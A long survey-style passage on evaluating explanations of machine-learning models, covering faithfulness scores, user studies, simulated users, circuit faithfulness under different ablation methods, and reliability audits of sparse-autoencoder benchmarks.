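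Combining metrics did not help. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations with five types of predictive model, and even the best type did worse on average than always guessing the mean rating. The small sample may be partly responsible, because each dataset supplied only 25 or 30 explanations, enough to reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more.

The result is evidence against using these metrics to predict what lay people will like, but it has little bearing on faithfulness. The researchers kept only counterfactuals that changed the model's output, so all 85 were true in that basic sense, and most of the metrics measured other qualities.

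A closer test of faithfulness scores comes from Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. They showed 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, predictions with bar charts of Shapley values and recorded 3,735 case reviews. Eight versions of the Shapley values differed in what replaced an absent feature. The researchers scored each version by deletion and insertion, using the model's uncertainty as the output. Three of the versions show how far the scores and the reviewers diverged:

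| What replaces an absent feature | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Odds of a "clear" rating, relative to the average explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.11 (best of eight) | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Values from cases with chosen model outputs | 0.18 | 0.95 (best of eight) | 0.68 |
| Values drawn separately for each feature | 0.16 | 0.75 (joint worst) | 1.52 (best of eight) |

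The methods that scored best on deletion and insertion were the two that people found most confusing. Scores varied widely between datasets, so the exact ranking is uncertain. But a case-by-case analysis that accounted for difficulty and experience also found no positive link between the standard scores and clarity or confidence. People tended to be more confident when explanations spread the credit over more features, contrary to the usual argument for sparsity.

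No version reliably improved the accuracy of decisions, but three clearly raised confidence. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that such explanations may encourage people to rely on a model without making better decisions. They also conclude that the scores fail to predict how useful an explanation is for decisions, but their evidence for this is weaker. The case-by-case analysis used clarity and confidence as outcomes, not accuracy, and accuracy hardly differed between versions, so there was little variation for any score to predict.

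### Why approval is the wrong yardstick for faithfulness

Defenders of faithfulness scores rightly reply that a low correlation with people's ratings is no evidence against a score, because whether an explanation describes a model correctly doesn't depend on how readers find it. A good score should sometimes disagree with people, as it would about the pneumonia model's asthma term.

A score that did match people's ratings could even be dangerous, because developers would tune their methods to it and produce explanations that people find convincing, whether or not they are true. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more when given misleading explanations than when given truthful ones that revealed the bias, so ratings would have favoured the misleading explanations.

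*What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024) proposes testing the parts of an explanation system separately. The part that computes an explanation needs mainly algorithmic tests, while user studies suit the part that presents it to people. If analysts find a bar chart of Shapley values confusing, the problem may be the chart rather than the method that computed the values.

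The reply doesn't apply to sparsity and tree depth. These are proxies for ease of reading, so evidence about readers can show that they fail. The reply is also not evidence that any particular faithfulness score works.

### When task performance can count against a score

Ratings measure people's opinions of an explanation, while task performance measures how well they can use it. Performance can be evidence of faithfulness only if the right answer to the task is a fact about the model. An apartment's price and a meal's fat content are facts about the world, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of a bad model may not help people estimate them, except by revealing that the model is bad.

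*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. It tests this by comparing an observer's predictions with and without the explanation. Suppose one method's explanations consistently get higher automatic scores, but people predict the model's response to changed inputs better with another method's. Either the score is wrong about those inputs, or people cannot use what the higher-scoring explanations contain. The result counts against the score only if researchers can rule out the second possibility.

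People's good performance with an explanation is also weak evidence that the explanation is faithful. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. Heatmaps made with LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, while heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, with overlapping margins of error. Random highlighting contains no information about why the model gave its answer, so most of the benefit may not have come from faithfulness.

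Guo and colleagues describe faithfulness as neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to improve human understanding. Moshkovitz and colleagues call it necessary in most cases but not sufficient. Much of this disagreement depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants better decisions can accept any explanation that leads to them, but an auditor who reports that a model ignores race needs that statement to be true.

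### Simulated users

One way to separate a poor explanation from a poor reader is to replace the reader with a machine. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, proposed a method that works as follows:

1. Choose a task and generate many questions with known answers, such as whether a model's output would rise if a certain feature rose.
2. Give a second model, the simulated user, the same information that a person would see, including the explanation, and train it to answer the questions.
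3. Test it on new questions, and repeat the process for each explanation method and for no explanation.

High accuracy shows that the explanations contain information that helps with the task. Chen and colleagues compared simulated users with people on three tasks. For predicting a model's output, they took the human results from an earlier experiment by Hase and Bansal. For the other two, they recruited 80 people each, 20 per condition. These are some of the results, with the simulated users' accuracy for the largest amount of data tried:

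| Task | Explanation | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| | None | 89% | 71% |
| Say whether raising a feature raises the output | LIME | 99.7% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | None | 60% | 49% |
| Say whether the training data contained a certain error | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | None (predictions only) | 67% | 41% |

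The simulated users were always more accurate than people, but where they showed a large gap between two explanations, people did too. LIME was better for the second task and SHAP for the third, so a single ranking of the methods would have been wrong for one of them. SHAP's failure on the second task fits Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about that kind of question.

If simulated users succeed with an explanation and people fail, the explanation contains the information but people can't extract it. Chen and colleagues don't model human factors such as cognitive biases, and they offer simulated users as a way to choose explanations for a user study, not as a replacement for one.

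A simulated user can also learn from an unfaithful explanation. Given Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical heatmaps, for example, it would soon learn to spot the model's errors from the highlighted punctuation. Researchers therefore need to check faithfulness separately.

### How much an explanation could be worth

Many user studies find no benefit from explanations. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve their quality. Such a result may mean that the explanations were bad or that the task left no room for improvement, and Guo and colleagues use decision theory to distinguish the two.

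Their starting point is a rational agent who knows how often each combination of information and outcome occurs and always takes the action with the best expected result. They define three quantities:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Theoretic value} &= R_X - R_\varnothing \\
\text{Human-complementary value} &= R_X - R_H \\
\text{Behavioural value} &= B_{\text{with}} - B_{\text{without}}
\end{aligned}$$

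$R_X$ is the agent's average score when it is given all the features of a case, $R_\varnothing$ is its score when it is given no information about the case, and $R_H$ is its score when it is given only the decision a person made without the explanation. $B_{\text{with}}$ and $B_{\text{without}}$ are the scores of real people with and without the explanation.

In an example from the paper, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a needless biopsy scores 0, and no biopsy scores, say, 0.5. If half of the patients have the disease and the agent knows nothing about each patient, either choice scores 0.5 on average. If the features reveal the disease perfectly, the agent orders biopsies only for the sick half and scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The theoretic value is therefore 0.25. If the agent could already score 0.70 from the doctors' decisions, the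 human-complementary value is only 0.05, so even an excellent explanation could add little.

In one of the reanalysed studies, people were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews unaided, so they had plenty of room to improve. In a second, they judged whether product reviews were positive. No type of explanation raised their accuracy by more than about one percentage point, and even expert-written explanations made no difference. The explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this before anyone ran the study.

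They also prove that if the rational agent already has a case's features and the model's prediction, it gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. Such explanations can only help people because people don't fully use the information they already have. How much an explanation helps therefore depends on the reader and the task, which no faithfulness score accounts for.

The proof doesn't cover every use of explanations. For example, an auditor may need to know whether a bank's model uses a permitted feature or a forbidden copy of it. The features and predictions would be the same either way, but a faithful explanation would differ. Since the auditor is trying to find out what the model has learned, the explanation's usefulness depends much more directly on its accuracy.

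### What researchers test in practice

Researchers rarely check whether explanations help people. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of 617 conference papers, 11% included user studies, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. Most of the papers (77%) proposed new explanation methods, and 17% proposed new evaluation metrics. The figure for user studies is uncertain because it relies on a language model's answers about the papers, and when the researchers checked a few of those answers, at least 11% were wrong. The survey also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

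Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a recent project. About 12% had run user studies, 35% had used quantitative metrics, and 44% had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, which favours plausible explanations. Nearly a quarter had assumed faithfulness or had not evaluated it. Three quarters still found the methods at least moderately helpful, but 44% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a main difficulty.

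## Scores for explanations of a network's internal workings

Most of the scores described so far use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they cannot distinguish the short program from the branching program, which compute the same outputs in different ways. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside a network and try to describe the computation itself. Such a description could in principle distinguish the two programs, but researchers still have to check whether it is right. They mostly do this by switching off parts of the network and measuring the output, which has the same difficulties as removal scores.

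### Faithfulness and completeness of a circuit

A language model reads a text as a sequence of words or word pieces and predicts the next one. Its two main kinds of component are attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each position. Each component reads a running total of the earlier components' outputs and adds its own output to it. A circuit is a subset of these components, or of the connections between them, that supposedly carries out a particular behaviour.

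One common test behaviour is subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should continue with "does" and not "do". Researchers measure performance, $m$, as the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define two scores for a circuit $C$ in a model $M$:

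$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness}(C) = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the full model's performance, $m(C)$ is its performance with everything outside the circuit switched off, $m(\overline{C})$ with only the circuit switched off, and $m(\varnothing)$ with everything switched off. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it performs as well alone as the full model does. Its completeness is 0, because the rest of the network performs no better without it than with everything switched off. Some papers also use "completeness" for the summation property, which is unrelated. Faithfulness and completeness resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but apply to network components instead of words.

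Suppose a network has three components. $P$ and $Q$ each output 1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular, while $K$ always outputs 1. The network's preference for the plural verb is $2PK + Q$, which is 3 for a plural subject and −3 for a singular one. We switch off a component by replacing its output with its average over equal numbers of singular and plural sentences. This average is 0 for $P$ and $Q$ and 1 for $K$.

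For a plural sentence and the circuit $\{P\}$, the preference with everything switched off is 2 × 0 × 1 + 0 = 0. With only $P$ working, it is 2 × 1 × 1 + 0 = 2, so the circuit's faithfulness is 2/3. With $P$ switched off and the rest working, the preference is 2 × 0 × 1 + 1 = 1, so the circuit's completeness is 1/3. For singular sentences, the preferences have the opposite sign and the scores are the same.

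Researchers need both scores because networks often have backups. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which other attention heads contributed more when researchers disabled important ones. If either of two heads can perform the task alone, a circuit that contains only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, which is perfect, and a completeness of 1, which is the worst possible, much like a rationale that names only one of the OR model's two features.

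An average can also hide errors. If the full model's performance is 5 on each of two sentences and the circuit's is 8 and 2, the circuit's faithfulness is 1 even though it is wrong about both. Many researchers therefore measure faithfulness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_M \parallel p_C) = \sum_w p_M(w) \log \frac{p_M(w)}{p_C(w)}$$

This compares the probabilities that the full model and the circuit give to every possible next word $w$. It is 0 if they match and positive otherwise, so errors on different sentences can't cancel out.

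The scores also depend on the units from which researchers build a circuit. Arora and colleagues found that circuits in Llama 3.1 8B became about 100 times smaller when they used the neurons' activity inside the MLP blocks instead of the blocks' outputs. With a better method for selecting neurons, about 200 were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject-verb agreement. Many researchers had thought individual neurons were a poor choice because the resulting circuits were so large, but that size was partly due to using the blocks' outputs.

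### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Researchers can't simply take a component out of a network, because later components still need a value to work with. They replace its output instead, which they call ablation. There are three common ways to do this:

- Zero ablation replaces the output with zero.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over many texts.
- Resampling ablation replaces it with the component's output on another text, called the donor.

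The tiny network shows how much this choice can matter. For a plural sentence with a singular donor, the preferences and faithfulness scores are:

| Ablation | Everything off | Only $P$ working | Only $Q$ working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 (faithfulness 0) | 1 (faithfulness 1/3) |
| Mean | 0 | 2 (faithfulness 2/3) | 1 (faithfulness 1/3) |
| Resampling | −3 | 1 (faithfulness 2/3) | −1 (faithfulness 1/3) |

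Mean and resampling ablation rank $P$ above $Q$, but zero ablation reverses the order because of $K$, which carries no information about the subject but multiplies the output of $P$. Mean and resampling ablation leave $K$ at its usual value of 1, while zero ablation sets it to 0, making the output of $P$ 0 as well.

Miller and colleagues drew attention to this problem in real language models in 2024. They found that faithfulness depends on the type of ablation, and that changing the type can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits, as reported in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026). Research groups usually build one type of ablation into their software, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. Seth and colleagues' software reports six checks instead of a single number.

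Makou and colleagues measured the effect on a copying task by adding the same kind of extra connections to a partial circuit in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by 76 percentage points with resampling ablation, 14 with mean ablation and less than 1 with zero ablation. How much the connections appear to matter therefore depends heavily on the ablation method.

All three types can give the remaining components inputs unlike those they normally receive, an objection also raised against altered images and texts. Resampling can do this even though each replacement is a real output, because outputs from two different texts may never occur together.

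### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Geng, Zhang and colleagues examined in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) whether a circuit can score higher on faithfulness than another of the same size that reproduces the model's behaviour better. They used four tasks for which researchers had already published circuits in trained language models, such as predicting a year later than one in the prompt. They also used ten small benchmark models whose mechanisms are known.

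For each circuit, they measured faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts. On another 100, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model or, in the year task, how often it gave a valid answer. This second test always used resampling, with three donors for each prompt. They called a pair of circuits misranked if the one that did better on the second test was less faithful on the first.

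In the tiny network, $\{P\}$ and $\{Q\}$ are such a pair. Under zero ablation, $\{Q\}$ scores higher on faithfulness than $\{P\}$. But under resampling with equal numbers of singular and plural donors, $\{P\}$ always produces the same verb as the full network, while $\{Q\}$ does so only half the time.

Geng and colleagues began with the published circuits and the known mechanisms rather than searching for circuits. They randomly swapped some parts for others, keeping the size constant. When both tests used resampling, faithfulness misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs of altered circuits in the four trained-model tasks, and between 0.7% and 16.3% in the ten benchmark models. When the faithfulness test used zero ablation, it misranked 53.4% of pairs in the year task. In those misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher score was on average 25.5 percentage points worse.

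They then compared circuits found by four automatic methods. EAP and EAP-IG use gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. ACDC removes connections one by one and keeps those whose removal changes the output noticeably, while Edge-SP learns which connections to keep by optimisation. Each method ran 30 times on each task. For the four tasks in trained language models, the results for pairs from the same method were:

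| Method | Misranked with resampling | Average loss in behaviour | Misranked with zero ablation | Average loss in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% | 4.1 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% | 1.4 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% | 1.4 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% | 11.8 points |

The losses are averages over misranked pairs only. With 100 prompts, one percentage point is a single prompt. Many of the pairs misranked under resampling were therefore close to ties, and a different set of prompts might have reversed their order. The failures with zero ablation and Edge-SP are harder to explain this way. Changing the formula did not help much. With resampling, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of the pairs from all four methods together, and two scores based on the gap between right and wrong answers misranked 16.4% and 17.6%.

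Their measure of behaviour also depends on ablation, because a circuit can't run unless something replaces the rest of the network. Someone who trusted zero ablation could therefore argue that resampling had misranked the circuits. A further experiment gives more direct evidence that the replaced signals caused the misranking. Geng and colleagues took 100 misranked pairs and fed both circuits the true signals from the intact model through some of the excluded connections. In 96 pairs, the circuit with better behaviour then had higher faithfulness too. In the tiny network, restoring the true output of $K$ under zero ablation has the same effect, because it raises $\{P\}$ from 0 to 2 and leaves $\{Q\}$ at 1.

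In 60 of the pairs, restoring a small set of signals was enough, typically those entering a single component. But Geng and colleagues tried up to 50 random selections per pair and counted a success if any one worked on both sets of prompts, so the 96% figure is generous. They also acknowledge that the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not compute itself. The experiment shows that replaced signals can cause misranking, but not how much of it they cause.

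These problems don't show that published circuits are wrong. The published circuit for predicting indirect objects gave the same answer as the model in 99% of cases, which a random circuit of that size would be very unlikely to do. The circuit for completing Python documentation matched the model in only 34% of cases, which is a much better reason to doubt it than a small difference in faithfulness. Geng and colleagues point out that even a circuit that always agrees with the full model may reach its answers in a different way.

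### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Researchers often speak as if a task had only one circuit. When they find different circuits under different conditions, they may conclude that the model uses different mechanisms. In June 2026, Makou and colleagues tested this conclusion with a task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C again, and has to predict D.

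They chose the words from four frequency bands in the training data and added a mixed set as a control. The task is the same for rare and common words. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five sets on each of five Pythia models, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

The models seem to treat rare and common words similarly, even though ACDC found somewhat different circuits for them. Connections that ACDC had selected for only one band also helped with the others, providing 81% to 97% of the benefit they gave on their own band. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by at least three of the five sets were enough for at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Circuits from the same band did overlap slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the circuits for rarer words were larger in all but the smallest model.

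Even repeated runs on the same band produced different circuits. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three runs. Yet each circuit did about as well on the test data from another run as on its own, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017, so the search had found several sets of connections that could do the same job. The model was the same in every run, so the variation can't be due to differences between retrained models, which could explain Liu and Udell's unstable feature rankings.

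A second experiment by Makou and colleagues showed that their tests could detect real differences. They trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by direct ablation that six of the networks used different components for each rule. The tests found the difference in all six. But the word-frequency result rules out only fairly large differences between connections. There could still be very small effects, or differences at particular positions in the text or between features inside a component.

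Makou and colleagues also found that a common shortcut, the source-level test, makes circuits look much better than they are. If a circuit includes one of an attention head's many outgoing connections, an edge-level test keeps only that connection, while a source-level test keeps all of them, including those that the search rejected. In the largest model, the connections common to all five sets had an accuracy of only about 12% in the edge-level test. The source-level test raised this by 85 percentage points, but the higher figure includes the effect of connections outside the circuit.

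A high faithfulness score in an edge-level test is good evidence that the selected connections are sufficient under that type of ablation, but poor evidence that the model relies on exactly those connections. Makou and colleagues recommend running the search several times and keeping the connections that most runs select.

### A defence of mean ablation

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the connection weights to be zero, to make the models' circuits simpler. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. To find a circuit, they deleted as many parts as possible while keeping the error on a task below a fixed limit, replacing each deleted part with its average value over the training data. The resulting circuits had about one sixteenth as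 many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. One circuit, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, has 12 parts and 9 connections.

Gao and colleagues' trust in these circuits depends on mean ablation, and they respond to three objections to it. One is that averages can put the network into a state that never occurs naturally. They reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on parts it supposedly doesn't need, and even then they expect unnatural values to harm performance much more often than they help. Another is that mean ablation can affect performance unpredictably. They think this would usually make circuits look worse rather than better.

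An average still removes variation that the model may need. To reduce this risk, Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuit was necessary. When they ablated it and left everything else in place, the model's performance on the task collapsed.

They also explain why resampling from a closely matched prompt can miss part of a circuit. In one task, the model must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name and differ only in what the variable holds. Replacing a signal with the one from the matching prompt therefore leaves the name intact, and a circuit can get a good score without the part that carries the name. Replacing the signal with its average over the training data removes the name, so the missing part shows up as an error.

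This is a good defence of a high score for a single circuit, but it is less convincing for comparisons, because ablation can harm one circuit more than another. In the tiny network, zero ablation never improves performance, yet it reverses the ranking of $\{P\}$ and $\{Q\}$. The defence also assumes that unnatural values rarely help a circuit, but a search that tries many circuits and keeps the best may find the ones they do help. Heatmap methods trained on deletion scores carry a similar risk.

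Gao and colleagues consider some form of causal scrubbing, a stricter test than mean ablation, necessary for full confidence in an explanation. Causal scrubbing requires that parts the explanation calls irrelevant be replaceable with any value they take on real data, not just their average, and that values the explanation treats as equivalent be interchangeable. Their circuits do not fully pass this test, and in early experiments the first requirement alone was much harder to meet than mean ablation.

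### Four proxies for a sparse autoencoder

A circuit made of attention heads or neurons can be hard to interpret because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders, which Xie and Al-Moubayed used on GPT-2 Small, try to find better units. They approximate the network's activity at one point, a long list of numbers $x$, as

$$x \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{k} z_j\, d_j$$

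Each $d_j$ is one of $k$ learned items, $z_j$ is how strongly that item is active, and $b$ is a constant. Nearly all the $z_j$ are zero for any one word. Training rewards an accurate approximation that uses few active items. Researchers hope that each item matches a feature the network uses, such as "this text is in French".

Nobody has a list of a real network's features to compare the items with, so researchers rely mainly on four proxies:

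- Reconstruction measures how closely the sum reproduces $x$, usually as explained variance. This is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an approximation no better than the average activity.
- Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe an item from texts that activate it. Another model then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the item.
- Sparse probing tests whether a simple classifier can recognise a known concept, such as a person's profession, from just a few items.
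- Causal editing tests whether changing certain items changes one fact in the model's output, such as the country a city is in, but leaves related facts alone.

All four are reasonable criteria, but an autoencoder could do well on them with items that mix the network's real features or merely correlate with them.

### Partly random autoencoders with good scores

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used artificial data to test the link between reconstruction and the recovery of real features. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features, and made each example by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four leading autoencoder designs, each with 3,200 items, and looked for the item closest to each true feature.

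When all features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, had a close match for only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%. Explained variance therefore did not distinguish TopK from the designs that recovered far fewer features.

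The autoencoders mostly found the most common features, so the low percentages understate their usefulness for some purposes. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, so an autoencoder that found only those would still describe much of the data. It would be much less useful for finding a rare feature, such as one active only when a model is about to refuse a request.

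Korznikov and colleagues built partly random baselines for real language models. These baselines test the scores themselves, much as randomisation checks test the heatmaps that explanation methods produce. One baseline fixes the items $d_j$ at random directions and learns only when to use them. Another fixes the connections that determine when each item is active and learns the items. The third trains the items but keeps them within a limited distance of their random starting points. If a proxy shows that an autoencoder has learned meaningful items, a fully trained autoencoder should score far higher than these baselines.

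The difference was small on all four proxies:

| Proxy | Partly random baselines | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These baselines are only partly random. In the third one, each item must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, an item can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any direction. This baseline can therefore learn quite a lot, which may explain part of its success. The other two baselines also learn half of the autoencoder normally.

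The experiment is strong evidence that a good score is not enough to establish that an autoencoder has found a network's own features. It doesn't show that fully trained autoencoders have failed to find them, because a trained item might describe a real feature correctly even if a partly random one with the same score does not.

### An audit of the benchmark scores

Researchers usually compare autoencoders with a collection of scores called SAEBench. In May 2026, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, set out five things that a good proxy should do:

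1. It should rise with the autoencoder's true quality, wherever that is known.
2. It should rise as the autoencoder trains.
3. It should give nearly the same result when researchers repeat it with a different random seed.
4. It should distinguish autoencoders by clearly more than its own random variation.
5. It should rank them in the same order when researchers change settings that ought not to matter.

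For the criterion about true quality, Chanin used an artificial model with 16,384 known features. As in real language, some features were correlated, and some could occur only with a broader "parent" feature. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders of five designs, measured how closely their items matched the true features, and checked whether the proxies ranked the autoencoders in the same order. This test covered sparse probing and two scores based on switching off items.

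Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) starts with classifiers for several related concepts, such as different professions. It switches off the items that most affect one classifier and measures how much more that classifier's accuracy falls than the others'. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which all the doctors are men. It switches off the items most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

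The rank correlations with true quality, where 1 is a perfect match, depended on how many items each score used:

| Score | Few items | More items | Most items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16 items) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 items) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 items) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

The sparse probing figures cover concepts that combine two or three features. TPP did not correlate with true quality at its usual setting of 10 items. It correlated more strongly with quality on a control test that used features the autoencoders were too small to have learned, so it was probably measuring something else. SCR looks acceptable at 10 items, but at that setting it ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. At 500 items, better autoencoders tended to get worse scores.

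TPP and SCR also failed on a real language model. With 500 items, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using them.

The most reliable score was a version of sparse probing called sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets instead of the original five. Repeating it with a new seed changed the result by about 0.2%, and it clearly separated autoencoders of very different designs. But researchers usually want to compare small variations of one design. Chanin trained four such variants three times each and examined 34 measures. Only seven measures distinguished the variants better than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. On nine of the other measures, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

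Sparse probing scores also hit a ceiling. When the concept was a single feature, nearly every autoencoder in the artificial test scored above 0.99 with 16 items, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A score can rank autoencoders in roughly the right order even if mediocre ones do very well on it, which may help explain how sparse probing can correlate with true quality in Chanin's test and still barely distinguish Korznikov and colleagues' baselines from trained autoencoders.

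Reconstruction has the opposite strengths. It was the steadiest measure in the audit and best distinguished between autoencoders, but in Korznikov and colleagues' test it gave the same result for very different rates of recovery. In ISO 5725's terms, it is precise but may lack trueness.

Automated interpretability and causal editing need real language, so Chanin could not test them against known features. They did fairly well on some other criteria, but there is still no direct evidence that they track true quality. Both artificial tests also assume that a network's activity is a sum of a few fixed directions. If real networks work differently, there may be no true list of features for an autoencoder to find, and a score that passes these tests might still be misleading.

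### Testing explanations on the intact network

Flaws in the scores don't settle whether the explanations are right, but other experiments give more direct evidence. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways features have failed in use. Changing one feature often affects more than one behaviour, and the same change may work on one input but not on a similar one. In one case, researchers found a feature for refusing requests in chat-formatted text, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text.

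Features that always occur together cause the same difficulty here as they do for attributions. In an example from Lee and colleagues, every doctor in a model's training data is a man and every man is a doctor, so a neuron that is active for all of them might represent "doctor" or "male". One can tell which only by testing the neuron on a text about a doctor who is not a man or a man who is not a doctor.

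Gao and colleagues also used unusual texts to test one of their circuits, which controls whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. According to their explanation, the circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a higher average indicates a nested list (a list inside another list). If this is right, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close it with only one bracket. Extra open brackets in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close a simple list with two.

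Both tricks worked on the full model, with nothing switched off. The long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, so failure on long lists alone would be weak evidence for this circuit. But in the sparse model, the errors appeared as the signal thought to measure depth grew weaker, consistent with the explanation's prediction.

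## Why faithfulness scores disagree and how to choose among them

Different faithfulness scores often favour different explanations of the same output. The scores may be poor measures of one quality, or they may measure several qualities that share a name. Better measurement would help only in the first case. Several groups have tested the scores to find out which is true.

### Reliability tests from psychology

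*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) tested whether scores used to grade heatmaps give consistent results. Psychologists test questionnaires the same way, because they can't look up a person's true level of anxiety. The study used one image classifier, 10,000 small photographs and four attribution methods, including SHAP and gradient × input. It also included an edge detector as a control, because its output doesn't depend on the classifier.

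They computed two versions of AOPC, Samek and colleagues' removal score. The usual version alters the pixels with the highest attributions first. The other starts with the lowest, so the output should fall slowly if the heatmap is good. They also altered pixels one at a time and correlated each change in the output with the pixel's attribution.

A consistent score should rank the methods in much the same order on every photograph. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

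$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is how much the rankings disagree, and $D_e$ is how much they would disagree by chance. Alpha is 1 if every photograph gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value in the experiment was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. For the one-pixel correlation, alpha never exceeded 0.18.

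A low alpha means that a method's average score is a poor guide to whether its heatmap of a particular photograph is the best one. It doesn't prove that the faithfulness score is wrong. If a method described the classifier well on frogs and badly on ships, even a perfectly accurate score would rank the methods differently from one photograph to the next.

SHAP and gradient × input scored best on the version of AOPC that perturbs the pixels with the highest attributions first. On the version that perturbs those with the lowest attributions first, the edge detector scored best and gradient × input worst. The edge detector ignores the classifier, so its top score must reflect something other than faithfulness.

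Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that an edge detector gives low values to large areas of plain colour, and replacing such an area with the average colour removes little information. The second is that SHAP and gradient × input give negative values to pixels that count against the predicted class, so starting with the lowest values removes those pixels instead of irrelevant ones. The experiment used one classifier and one dataset, so it shows that these scores can be unreliable but not how often they are.

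### Telling explanations from random numbers

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, compared four attributions for a classifier's prediction on a film review from a standard dataset, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Sufficiency ranked LIME's attribution last, while another score, the share of words a researcher must delete before the prediction changes, ranked it first.

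To decide which scores to trust, Chan and colleagues defined a score's diagnosticity as the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

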